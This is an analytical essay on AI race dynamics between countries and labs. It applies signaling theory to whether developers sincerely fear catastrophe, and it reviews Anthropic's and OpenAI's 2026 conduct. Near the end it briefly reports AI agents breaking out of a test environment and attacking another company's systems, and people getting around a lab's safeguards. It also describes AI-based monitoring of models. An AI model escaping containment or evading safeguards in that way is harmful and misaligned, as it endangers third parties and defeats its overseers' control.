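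The model is more useful for showing how a country's position affects its conduct. Suppose one country is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. The leader would pause however small the harm from a catastrophe (C), because racing would put a nearly certain victory at risk. The country behind would race until C reached 3.9. If both countries put C at 3, the leader would pause and the other would race, and an observer who inferred their beliefs from their conduct would wrongly conclude that the leader feared catastrophe more.

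Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that governments have heard the warnings, but it can't show whether any of them puts C at 1 or at 10, and their conduct in the model depends on that value.

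### Whether it is too late to hold back

Tan explains that fear restrains countries in these models but not in his because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when a country can still influence whether its rival takes part. Tan's model assumes that r is 1. Both models give the same result in that case. The disagreement is over whether r is 1, and in his remark, Bessent sides with Tan.

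*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, then racing to build it raises the risk of both war between great powers and losing control of the AI. The paper concludes that governments that want to survive should prefer to cooperate, and that the obstacle is a lack of trust.

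Fudenberg (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, and suggests that the firms could also represent the United States and China. Either firm can stop racing, but neither knows whether the other is rational enough to stop in response. If they have little trust in each other's rationality, they always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms almost always stop.

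Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 468* that, in this model, a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. Better monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, until monitoring becomes good enough to make an early stop more likely again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies rivals that slow down to a safer pace without stopping. They can sustain that pace if the danger is high enough, even when cheating takes a long time to detect, but they can't sustain it at all if the danger is low enough. Racing remains a stable outcome in every case. So fear of catastrophe can restrain countries in the middle of a race, but they may still race because of what each believes about the other.

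### How speed looks from the other side

In an influential 1978 account of the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a country that arms itself to feel safer can frighten its neighbor into arming too, which may leave both in more danger. Abraham and colleagues explain that this is especially likely when neither can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to draw for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or attack someone else's, and a data center looks the same from outside either way.

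A similar spiral can start when governments misread each other's beliefs. For example, a country with a c of 30 should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than 47% likely to accelerate. At first, it thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is determined to race and a 60% chance that the rival is cautious and will hold back. Then it sees the rival building enormous data centers.

Suppose 95% of determined governments would have built them by now, and 80% of cautious ones would have too, because they want economic growth. The country should then raise its estimate of the chance that its rival is determined from 40% to 44%, and continue to hold back. If it wrongly thinks only 40% of cautious governments would have built them, it will raise its estimate to 61% and accelerate. This is the same mistake the students made when they read too much into an assigned essay about Castro.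 If the rival makes it too, both will race even though both were worried, and each will take the other's speed as proof that it was right about its rival.

Official explanations can worsen the spiral. Bessent's remark implies that American speed depends on Chinese speed, so a Chinese official could conclude that the United States would slow down if China did. But the official could more easily conclude that Washington has already made up its mind about what China will do, so offering to pause would be pointless.

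A government may also frighten its rival even when the rival knows it takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country with a decisive lead in AI might convince another that it wouldn't use that lead to override the other's sovereignty. Without such assurance, the weaker country might attack first. Careful work on keeping AI under control wouldn't reassure the weaker country much, because a controllable AI would also be a better weapon.

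### Warnings that look like tricks

Showing evidence of the danger to the rival may not correct this kind of misreading. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, explains why. It describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting signs of catastrophic risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

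The model predicts a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed. Each lab is so afraid of losing its position that it waits for too high a level of risk before acting, and as a result even a compelling warning doesn't get the labs to act together. An observer might think that neither lab believed the warning, when both may have believed it and been afraid to act first.

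The paper also finds that a lab can damage its credibility by disclosing evidence selectively. If it shares mainly evidence that makes the danger look severe, its rival has reason to distrust everything it shares, because the lab would benefit if fear slowed the rival down.

An example shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is about to appear, and that the United States would warn them 90% of the time if it were. If they suspect Washington would also send the warning 60% of the time when there was no such danger, a warning should raise their estimate only to 14%. If Chinese experts could check the evidence, and this cut the 60% to 5%, a warning should raise the estimate to 67%.

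The paper concludes that a warning is most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence itself. This suggests that governments should share the tests behind a warning, and reassuring results as well as alarming ones. But such a rival may be about to discover the danger anyway, while one that is years behind needs the warning more and has less reason to believe it. Convincing a rival is probably harder for governments than for labs, since intelligence agencies rarely want to reveal how they know something.

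A lab's safety warning can make a rival speed up even when the rival fully believes it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the lab has made progress, so its rival may hurry to catch up. The labs with the most valuable leads have the most to lose, so they keep quiet more often.

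In Ding's model, paying labs to report dangers can produce more warnings but also make the rival accelerate more often. As long as the rival accelerates after only some of the warnings, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so accelerations increase fourfold. If a lab warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still make an accident less likely overall.

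Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Altman, who had himself signed a statement about extinction from AI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity program, though Ding says one can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. A Chinese official would have even less reason than Altman to trust an American warning.

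### The US–China incident line

In September 2026, the White House and China's State Council announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due in November. Economic officials had already discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

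The agreement commits the two governments to very little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) found that the Chinese statement gave few details. The announcements don't define an incident or require either country to report one, test a model or slow down. In late November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

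A government with no fear of extinction would also want this channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, both governments would want a way to explain that it wasn't an act of war. Suppose 90 of 100 worried governments would agree to such a channel, and 80 of 100 unworried ones. An observer who gave a government a 50% chance of being worried should raise that to only 53% when it agrees.

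The channel may be more useful for preventing mistakes than for revealing beliefs. Officials who talk regularly should find it easier to ask whether a new data center is what it looks like. But a dedicated line doesn't by itself let the receiving government check a warning. In Ding's model, a narrower confidential channel makes public warnings less likely to provoke a rival. The US–China line, however, carries warnings directly to the rival, so they would still reveal the sender's progress.

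### The White House Accord

A few days after the summit, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The promises are voluntary and create no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

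The Accord is weak evidence that the administration fears a catastrophe. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, speaking at the White House, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A government that thought AI was perfectly safe would want that confidence too, especially if voters were nervous. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the danger, which is more direct evidence of what he thinks, although he could also be trying to calm people.

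Foreign governments can't learn much from a voluntary accord either. Audits may catch a dangerous model, but the accord doesn't force a company to delay one, so Beijing has no reason to expect American AI to arrive any later.

Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. A binding Accord would reveal more about officials' views than a voluntary one, because the administration has generally opposed binding rules and these would apply to American companies but not Chinese ones. An official who believed that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead would need a strong reason to accept rules that could slow American companies. That reason could be fear of catastrophe, but it might just be fear of losing an election.

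## What conduct would tell a worried developer from an unworried one?

Officials who accepted binding rules for their own country's AI companies would reveal something about their beliefs, because they would be giving something up. Economists have worked out more exactly when such a sacrifice reveals what a person privately knows or believes. Their standard example is hiring, where an employer can't tell at first how good an applicant will be.

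### Acts that only one type would pay for

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of workers. Each worker in the first group is worth 1 to an employer and each worker in the second is worth 2, whatever their education. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units has 1.25 left after subtracting the cost, more than the 1 she would earn without the education. A less productive worker would have only 0.5 left, so he doesn't get it. Employers can then tell the groups apart by their education.

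This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it, and if it cost both 1.5, nobody would. Economists call conduct separating if only one type engages in it, and say the types pool if they do the same thing. Pooling can happen even when the costs differ. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar game in which one possible outcome is that both kinds of worker skip education. So a worried developer may do nothing to reveal its worry because it doesn't expect anyone to draw the right conclusion.

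Worried and unworried AI developers often expect different benefits from the same act. Suppose success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth -100, and a safety measure would cut a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe by a twentieth. The measure lowers the expected loss by 0.5 for the worried developer, who puts the risk at 10%, but by only 0.005 for the unworried one, who puts it at 0.1%. If the measure costs 0.2, only the worried developer will adopt it. But if it also brings good publicity worth 0.3, both will. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) says that only behavior with "real net costs when faked" can work as a signal, and good publicity reduces the net cost.

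Conduct won't perfectly separate worried developers from unworried ones. Suppose 60% of worried developers and 15% of unworried ones would take a certain action. Seeing a developer take it quadruples the odds that the developer is worried, so an observer who had put the chance of worry at 50% should raise it to 80%, and one who had put it at 20% should raise it to 50%. If the developer doesn't take the action, the observer who started at 50% should go down to 32%.

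A second act of the same kind would raise that observer's estimate from 80% to 94% if the two acts were independent, but they usually aren't. An unworried company that did the first for publicity will probably do the second for the same reason. If 60% of such companies would do the second, compared with 80% of worried ones, the estimate rises only to 84%.

### Spending money and tying hands

Political scientists have used the same reasoning to explain how governments convince each other that they are serious. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands,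 although this makes war more likely. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real crisis.

Sunk costs may be a poor guide to what AI developers believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why they are also a poor way for a country about to dominate the world to prove that it is peaceful. An aggressive country gains more from being thought peaceful than a peaceful one does, so it will pay at least as much. Similarly, an unworried company might gain a lot from seeming worried, if regulators relaxed and safety researchers came to work for it. Suppose seeming worried is worth 0.8 to the unworried company, while the worried one cares only about the catastrophe. If the safety measure in the earlier example cost 0.7, only the unworried company would buy it, so buying it would be evidence that a company was unworried.

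A developer could bind itself to an announced limit by giving $10 billion to independent trustees, who would return the money if it kept to the limit and give the money away if it didn't. But $10 billion would be a small penalty for a developer that expects to win trillions by breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a similar arrangement for governments.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) uses the term "reducible costs" for payments that can be earned back, and adds a fourth kind, costs that a government commits itself to pay later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds helped only when they were high. But the experiments measured what persuades an audience, and an unworried company can easily afford a persuasive signal if it is cheap.

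CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of cost to AI developers as well as governments. It lists investing in models whose workings people can interpret as one example of a reducible cost. Being able to interpret a model would help a developer find out whether it was dangerous, but would also help sell it to banks and hospitals, so an unworried company might make the same investment.

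Statements of good intentions take even less effort. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that they can't show ethical intent on their own, because to do so they would have to reliably accompany ethical behavior. Rosenstock also warns that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. A company that gave up a year of progress to prove its concern might no longer be at the frontier by the time anyone was convinced. The most useful tests are therefore based on conduct that a worried developer could adopt while staying competitive.

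### Precautions that cost almost nothing

A worried developer has no excuse for skipping a precaution that takes almost no time or money, whatever its reason for racing. If it thinks AI is coming anyway, it still wants its own AI to be safe. If it races because it thinks its rivals are reckless, it has even more reason to be careful. Investors would barely notice the expense.

Taking an easy precaution is weak evidence that a developer is worried, because most developers would take it anyway. Failing to take it is much stronger evidence that the developer is unworried. Suppose 95% of worried developers and 70% of unworried ones would take the precaution. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer is worried should raise that to only 58% on learning that the developer took it, but lower it to 14% on learning that the developer didn't.

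OpenAI's old policy of silencing departing employees is an example. Letting them speak freely would not have used any chips or delayed any models, and former employees are among the people most likely to know about a danger the company has missed. It is hard to see how competition with Google, or the need to stay at the frontier, could justify keeping them quiet.

The main confounder is carelessness. Lawyers at a large company may put a clause in a contract without asking anyone who worries about extinction, and a safety team may leave a simple job undone because each member thinks somebody else is doing it. A company's refusal to take an easy precaution therefore reveals more if someone has already pointed the precaution out to its leaders. OpenAI dropped its policy after it became public, but an unworried company would also have wanted to end the embarrassment.

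### Offers to stop if rivals stop

A developer that races only because others do should be glad to stop if all the others stop too. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 1 and a catastrophe −100, and that the developer expects to win the race. Racing is then worth −9.1 to the worried developer and about 0.9 to the unworried one. If stopping is worth zero to both, a halt by everyone leaves the worried developer 9.1 better off and the unworried one about 0.9 worse off.

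Anthropic made such an offer in June 2026, but an unworried developer can safely do the same if it expects others to refuse. If there is a 2% chance that they will accept, its expected loss is only 0.018, which a little good publicity would more than offset. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss rises to 0.45. An offer is therefore stronger evidence of worry when rivals are likely to accept it, and an offer that depends on China is weaker evidence if everyone assumes, as Scott Bessent did in September, that China won't pause.

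An unworried company in the lead might also want everyone to stop so that it can stay ahead. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) objected to letting companies "form a cartel" by suspending antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. A safety agreement and a cartel can look much alike from outside, since in both, competitors promise not to outdo each other.

A developer's offer to pause is better evidence of worry if the developer also makes the offer easier to accept. It could pay for research on how to verify a pause, or let inspectors into its data centers before its rivals do. An unworried developer that was counting on its rivals to refuse would be reluctant to do either.

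### Rules that would hurt the developer most

Backing a law that would hurt a developer more than its rivals is good evidence of concern, because an unworried developer would normally fight it. Dario Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53. That would be good evidence of concern if the stronger version would have hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

But large companies sometimes want regulation because it keeps smaller ones out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major airline, or "trunk carrier". The column says the airlines had captured the board.

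Comparing what a rule would cost different companies helps show who would benefit from it. Suppose a license to build advanced AI cost $100 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the license would take about 0.15% of it, compared with half the revenue of a startup that earned $200 million. CSET lists licensing requirements among its examples of sunk costs, but a big developer that asked for this license would be seeking protection from smaller competitors as much as accepting a cost.

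A law that made the company with the strongest model wait three months before training the next one would be a better test, because only the leader would have to wait. The leader's support for the law would be strong evidence that it was worried. An observer would learn less if the leader opposed it, because a worried leader might also object if it thought the company in second place was reckless.

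Support for a law is also weak evidence of worry if the law has little chance of passing. As long as the Trump administration largely opposes binding rules, a company can call for strict federal regulation without much risk of having to obey it soon. Its lobbyists' requests in the last week before a vote are better evidence.

### When the stated reason lapses

A developer that gives a reason for racing implies that it would behave differently without that reason, so one test is whether it does so when the reason no longer applies. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he passed this test by leaving when he learned that Germany was not building one. OpenAI set up a similar test when it promised in its 2018 draft charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival.

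An unworried developer doesn't need to slow down when its stated reason for racing no longer applies, because that was never why it was racing. It will usually find another reason. But a worried developer may also switch reasons, and do so honestly, because most developers have several at once. Suppose one races because it fears a rival, thinks AI is coming anyway and needs to keep its investors. If each reason has a 20% chance of disappearing within five years, and they are independent, the chance that all three will disappear is less than 1%. So the developer might never have to slow down, however worried it was.

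It would help if developers said beforehand which events would make them change course, and how. A company that says it races because of China, for example, could say what it would do if American intelligence agencies concluded that Chinese developers were three years behind. Without a statement like that, an observer can't tell whether the company has long held the reason it gives or came up with it recently.

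### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken, but how much it gains by doing so depends heavily on how worried it is. Suppose ten years of safety research have brought the risk of catastrophe down to 10%, and further research keeps reducing it at the same proportional rate. Three more months would then bring it down to about 9.4%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the delay reduces the worried developer's expected loss by 0.56. It reduces the unworried developer's by about a hundredth as much. If each of them would lose 0.1 by delaying, only the worried one would accept the delay.

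Amodei's account of holding back the first Claude model is an example of what to look for, but a delay alone doesn't show what the developer feared. Companies also delay products because of poor performance, scarce chips, or the risk of a lawsuit. Spence notes that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, and a delay can likewise signal only some fears.

Spending on safety research is ambiguous evidence of worry for a similar reason. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes on a talk with Amodei when he was a researcher at OpenAI, records his view that the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for solving today's problems. If he was right, an unworried company would fund much of the same research. Clearer signs of worry would be work that is useful only if AI is very dangerous, or a decision to delay a product that was ready to sell.

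### New evidence while rivals keep going

Comparing a developer's conduct before and after bad news can reveal more about how worried it is than its conduct at any one time, provided its rivals haven't changed pace. Suppose a test produces a result that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A worried developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise its estimate to 25%, and an unworried one that put it at 0.1% should raise its estimate to about 0.3%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the worried developer's expected loss rises by 15 and the unworried one's by only 0.2, so we would expect the worried developer to change its conduct.

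*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the main bad news from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 10, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got around its safeguards and used its models to carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons. Amodei's call for a slowdown came two days later, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it.

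This looks like a reaction to new evidence, but the same events also gave unworried companies a reason to seem concerned, because they made lawsuits and regulation more likely. Jacob Coxon's resignation had also already drawn attention to Anthropic. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a developer found something alarming and changed its plans before anyone else knew. Outsiders will rarely see such cases, though embedded evaluators might.

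Bad news can also make a worried developer keener to race. The developer in the earlier example put the risk at 10% from its own AI and 15% from its rival's, and would go first for any prize above 5.6 when a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100. If the alarming test result applies to both systems, its estimates rise to 25% and about 35%. The gap between them almost doubles, so although the developer is much more frightened, it would now go first for any prize above about 0.5. It should slow down only if the evidence makes its own AI look worse compared with its rival's.

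### What people said before it paid

Some evidence about AI leaders is harder to fake because it is old. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from indices, such as age, which a person can't. What an executive said about AI before there were any AI companies to promote has become more like an index, because nobody can change it now. Private remarks are similarly useful evidence, as long as the speaker wasn't trying to win over the listener.

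Such evidence is an important part of Scott Alexander's October 2026 argument that the warnings are sincere. Alexander dates Amodei's concern to October 27, 2013, when Amodei joined a long strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make very advanced AI safe. MIRI (2014) lists him as a biophysics post-doc at Stanford, and he had no AI company or product at the time.

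The transcript supports a weaker claim than Alexander makes. He writes that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In the early part of the conversation published by MIRI (2014), that worry is mostly Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and Amodei questions him. Amodei agrees that an error in an AI that modifies itself could distort its purpose, but he doubts that using methods whose inner workings nobody understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. MIRI also edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it would be unwise to rely on its exact words.

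Still, people don't usually spend an afternoon arguing about a danger they think is imaginary. The meeting is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously when it brought him no money, but it doesn't show that he put the risk at 10% or 25%.

The evidence from 2017 is more direct. Alexander quotes a podcast in which Amodei, by then at OpenAI, described his work as mainly safety and said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley later recalled that when he presented a plan to avoid a catastrophic race, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of an old argument, and Amodei's later quarrel with OpenAI may have affected how people retell it. But Hedley's account fits what Amodei was saying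 in public at the time.

Altman's record is less consistent. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* contrasts his 2015 warning about superhuman AI with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but didn't mention extinction. The omission counts against the view that he has always said what he feared, and also against the view that he warned of extinction to get favorable laws, since he left it out when talking to the people who write them.

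Even a sincere warning from 2013 doesn't show what someone believes in 2026. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a type shift, where a signal is true when someone sends it but out of date by the time it matters. A person's fear may grow over time, or it may fade after they become a billionaire or spend years working with chatbots that mostly follow instructions.

Suppose that, when there was nothing to gain by it, 30% of people who were worried in 2013 said they were worried, and 2% of people who weren't worried said the same. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a speaker was worried in 2013 should raise that to 94% after finding such a warning. If 70% of the people who were worried in 2013 still are, and 20% of the others have become worried since, the chance that the speaker is worried today is only about 67%.

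### The charge that the warnings are a bid for power

Critics who think the warnings are a bid for power mostly point to who would benefit. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. In *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model—Not Humanity*, Willies (2026) points to soaring costs, weak profits and growing competition, and asks whether it is the companies, rather than humanity, that need saving.

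Worried and unworried companies both face these pressures. If nearly every large company would like its smaller rivals to face more rules, we can infer almost nothing about what a particular company fears from whether it would benefit from rules. The critics' argument would be stronger if they could show that companies warn more when they benefit more from warning, and stop when they don't benefit.

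Some evidence counts against the simple charge that AI companies warn of extinction to make money. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have generally played down the danger, though they also sell AI or the chips it runs on. If such warnings were an easy way to make money, they would probably have tried them. Critics could reply that the warnings are profitable mainly for a company like Anthropic, which markets itself as careful.

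Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have caused the companies trouble. They helped Bernie Sanders argue for a ban on superintelligence, and Dean Baker used them to argue that any company that believed them should shut down. But companies sometimes choose bad strategies, so this trouble doesn't prove that there was no plot.

Alexander's remaining argument is that experts who don't work for big AI companies are just as concerned. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander also relies on the 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, and adds that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

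Katja Grace had already led this survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Alexander's figure of "over half" is at or slightly above the top of the previous year's range. In the 2023 survey, 68% also thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers were therefore hopeful about AI and also thought it might be disastrous, which is roughly Amodei's stated position.

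Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern. Van Erven's objection is a good reason not to treat the answers as precise estimates of the danger. It matters less for judging sincerity, because an executive could honestly share a vague worry that many academics hold.

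The survey gives an observer a sensible starting point, though it can't show what any particular executive believes. If about half of AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, an executive who says the same isn't unusual, and critics need specific evidence to show that he is lying. This reasoning applies better to Amodei, who was a researcher himself, than to Altman or Musk, who came to AI as investors and founders.

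Executives can also sincerely fear AI and still want power. They may want rules that leave them in charge of it, because they trust themselves more than anyone else. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That position makes sense whether or not the companies' leaders mean what they say.

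### What each reason for racing predicts

The table shows how an unworried developer would probably behave on each test, and how four worried developers with different reasons for racing would behave.

| Test | Unworried | Worried, thinks AI is coming anyway | Worried, fears a more reckless rival | Worried, wants to make AI safer from the frontier | Worried, under pressure from investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
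| Cheap precautions | Skips some if nobody is watching | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them and shares them with rivals | Takes them |
| Offer to stop if rivals verifiably stop | Offers if it expects a refusal or wants to keep its lead | Would accept, but may think it pointless to ask | Offers if the feared rival is included | Offers and helps to develop ways of checking | Offers, because investors couldn't move to a faster rival |
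| Rules that hurt it more than its rivals | Opposes them | Prefers rules that bind everyone | Opposes them if they help the feared rival | Supports them if it can stay near the frontier | Supports mild ones and resists expensive ones |
| The stated reason lapses | Finds another reason | Slows down if rivals stop or fall far behind | Eases off if the rival quits or becomes as careful | Eases off if outsiders can do the same work | Slows down once it can afford to |
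| A lead over rivals | Uses it to earn more or get further ahead | Spends most of it on safety | Spends some, but keeps enough to win | Spends some, but stays near the frontier | Spends little |
| New evidence of danger | Fixes what looks bad and keeps its pace | Does more safety work, perhaps at the same pace | May speed up | Publishes the evidence and moves staff to safety | Delays a little, if investors will accept it |
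| Early or private statements | Shows little concern before it pays | Says that AI is dangerous and can't be stopped | Names the rival it fears | Discusses safety research | Sounds more worried than it does later in public |

Worried developers behave most alike on precautions that require little sacrifice. On the other tests, their conduct depends about as much on why they are racing as on their fear. A developer may speed up after an alarming discovery because it is unworried or because it is terrified of its rival. If it has a lead but doesn't use it to slow down, it may see nothing to fear, or it may have made promises to investors that leave no room for delay.

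An observer therefore has to know a developer's stated reason for racing before deciding what its conduct shows, and should try to learn that reason before the conduct occurs. A company that has always said it fears a particular rival should get some credit for racing harder while that rival is ahead, but one that first mentions the rival when asked why it hasn't slowed down should get much less.

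## What does the record of delays, dropped commitments and lobbying show?

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It replaced that promise with a weaker one in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, more than a thousand AI employees asked for help in slowing down, and Anthropic delayed its next model. A developer that didn't fear catastrophe might also have done several of these things.

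### The promise Anthropic dropped

Under the old policy, if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, the company was supposed to stop until the safeguards caught up, mostly regardless of what competitors were doing. The new policy still calls for a delay when Anthropic can't make a strong case that it has contained a catastrophic risk, but allows it to continue once rivals have nearly caught up.

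The company argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. Dario Amodei has since defended the change as necessary flexibility.

A company might drop such a promise because it had stopped worrying, or because it had decided that pausing alone was futile. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, thinks its rival is equally risky, and counts a catastrophe as a hundred times as bad as success is good. Under the racing condition, it should abstain if it thinks the rival has an even chance of building the technology anyway. It should race if it comes to think the rival is more than 91% likely to build, even if it is as worried as before. It should also race if its estimate of the danger falls below about 2%, even if it still gives the rival an even chance of building. Outsiders would see the same change of policy in both cases.

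Money could also explain the change. In 2023 the promise applied to models nobody had built yet, so it required little sacrifice. By 2026 Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused, a few months before it sold shares to the public. Companies find a promise harder to keep as it comes due, whether or not they fear catastrophe.

Anthropic's other conduct that year fits a belief that slowing down alone was futile somewhat better than it fits fading fear. The company kept the part of the policy about using up a lead, which it could also have dropped if it had stopped worrying. It held its Mythos models back from general release until June, and that month it said it would slow down if the other frontier developers verifiably did the same. But holding back models that can be used for hacking also makes commercial sense, and the June offer required nothing of Anthropic unless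 the others accepted it.

If 60% of worried companies and 80% of unworried ones would have weakened the promise in Anthropic's position, learning that Anthropic weakened it should lower a reader's estimate that the company is worried from 50% to 43%. The 60% and 80% are guesses, but they would have to be much further apart for the weakened promise to show whether Anthropic is worried.

The change matters more for how much credit readers should give the next promise. A public commitment constrains a company only if somebody punishes it for backing out. Critics did punish Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety's statement in November cited the dropped promise as a reason not to call the company safe. But investors still gave it a record sum nine months later. Every other AI company could see that, so a voluntary promise from any of them to stop in future now deserves less credit than it would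 have in 2023.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had made no comparable promise, but it was the first of the two companies to announce a slowdown in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes what the company did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

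OpenAI said the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a figure for either. It did estimate that monitoring, in which other AI systems check what a model is doing and alert staff to anything suspicious, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring continues to use computing power after the pause ends, which makes it harder to dismiss as a gesture.

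A company that was not worried about catastrophe would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, and any company in that position would want to prevent another attack and find out what had gone wrong before its customers, regulators and lawyers did. The hold on the largest training run is more informative, because OpenAI said it first wanted better security and more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended.

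The delay to customers seems to have been short. On August 7, OpenAI had decided that one of the models involved, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after announcing the slowdown.

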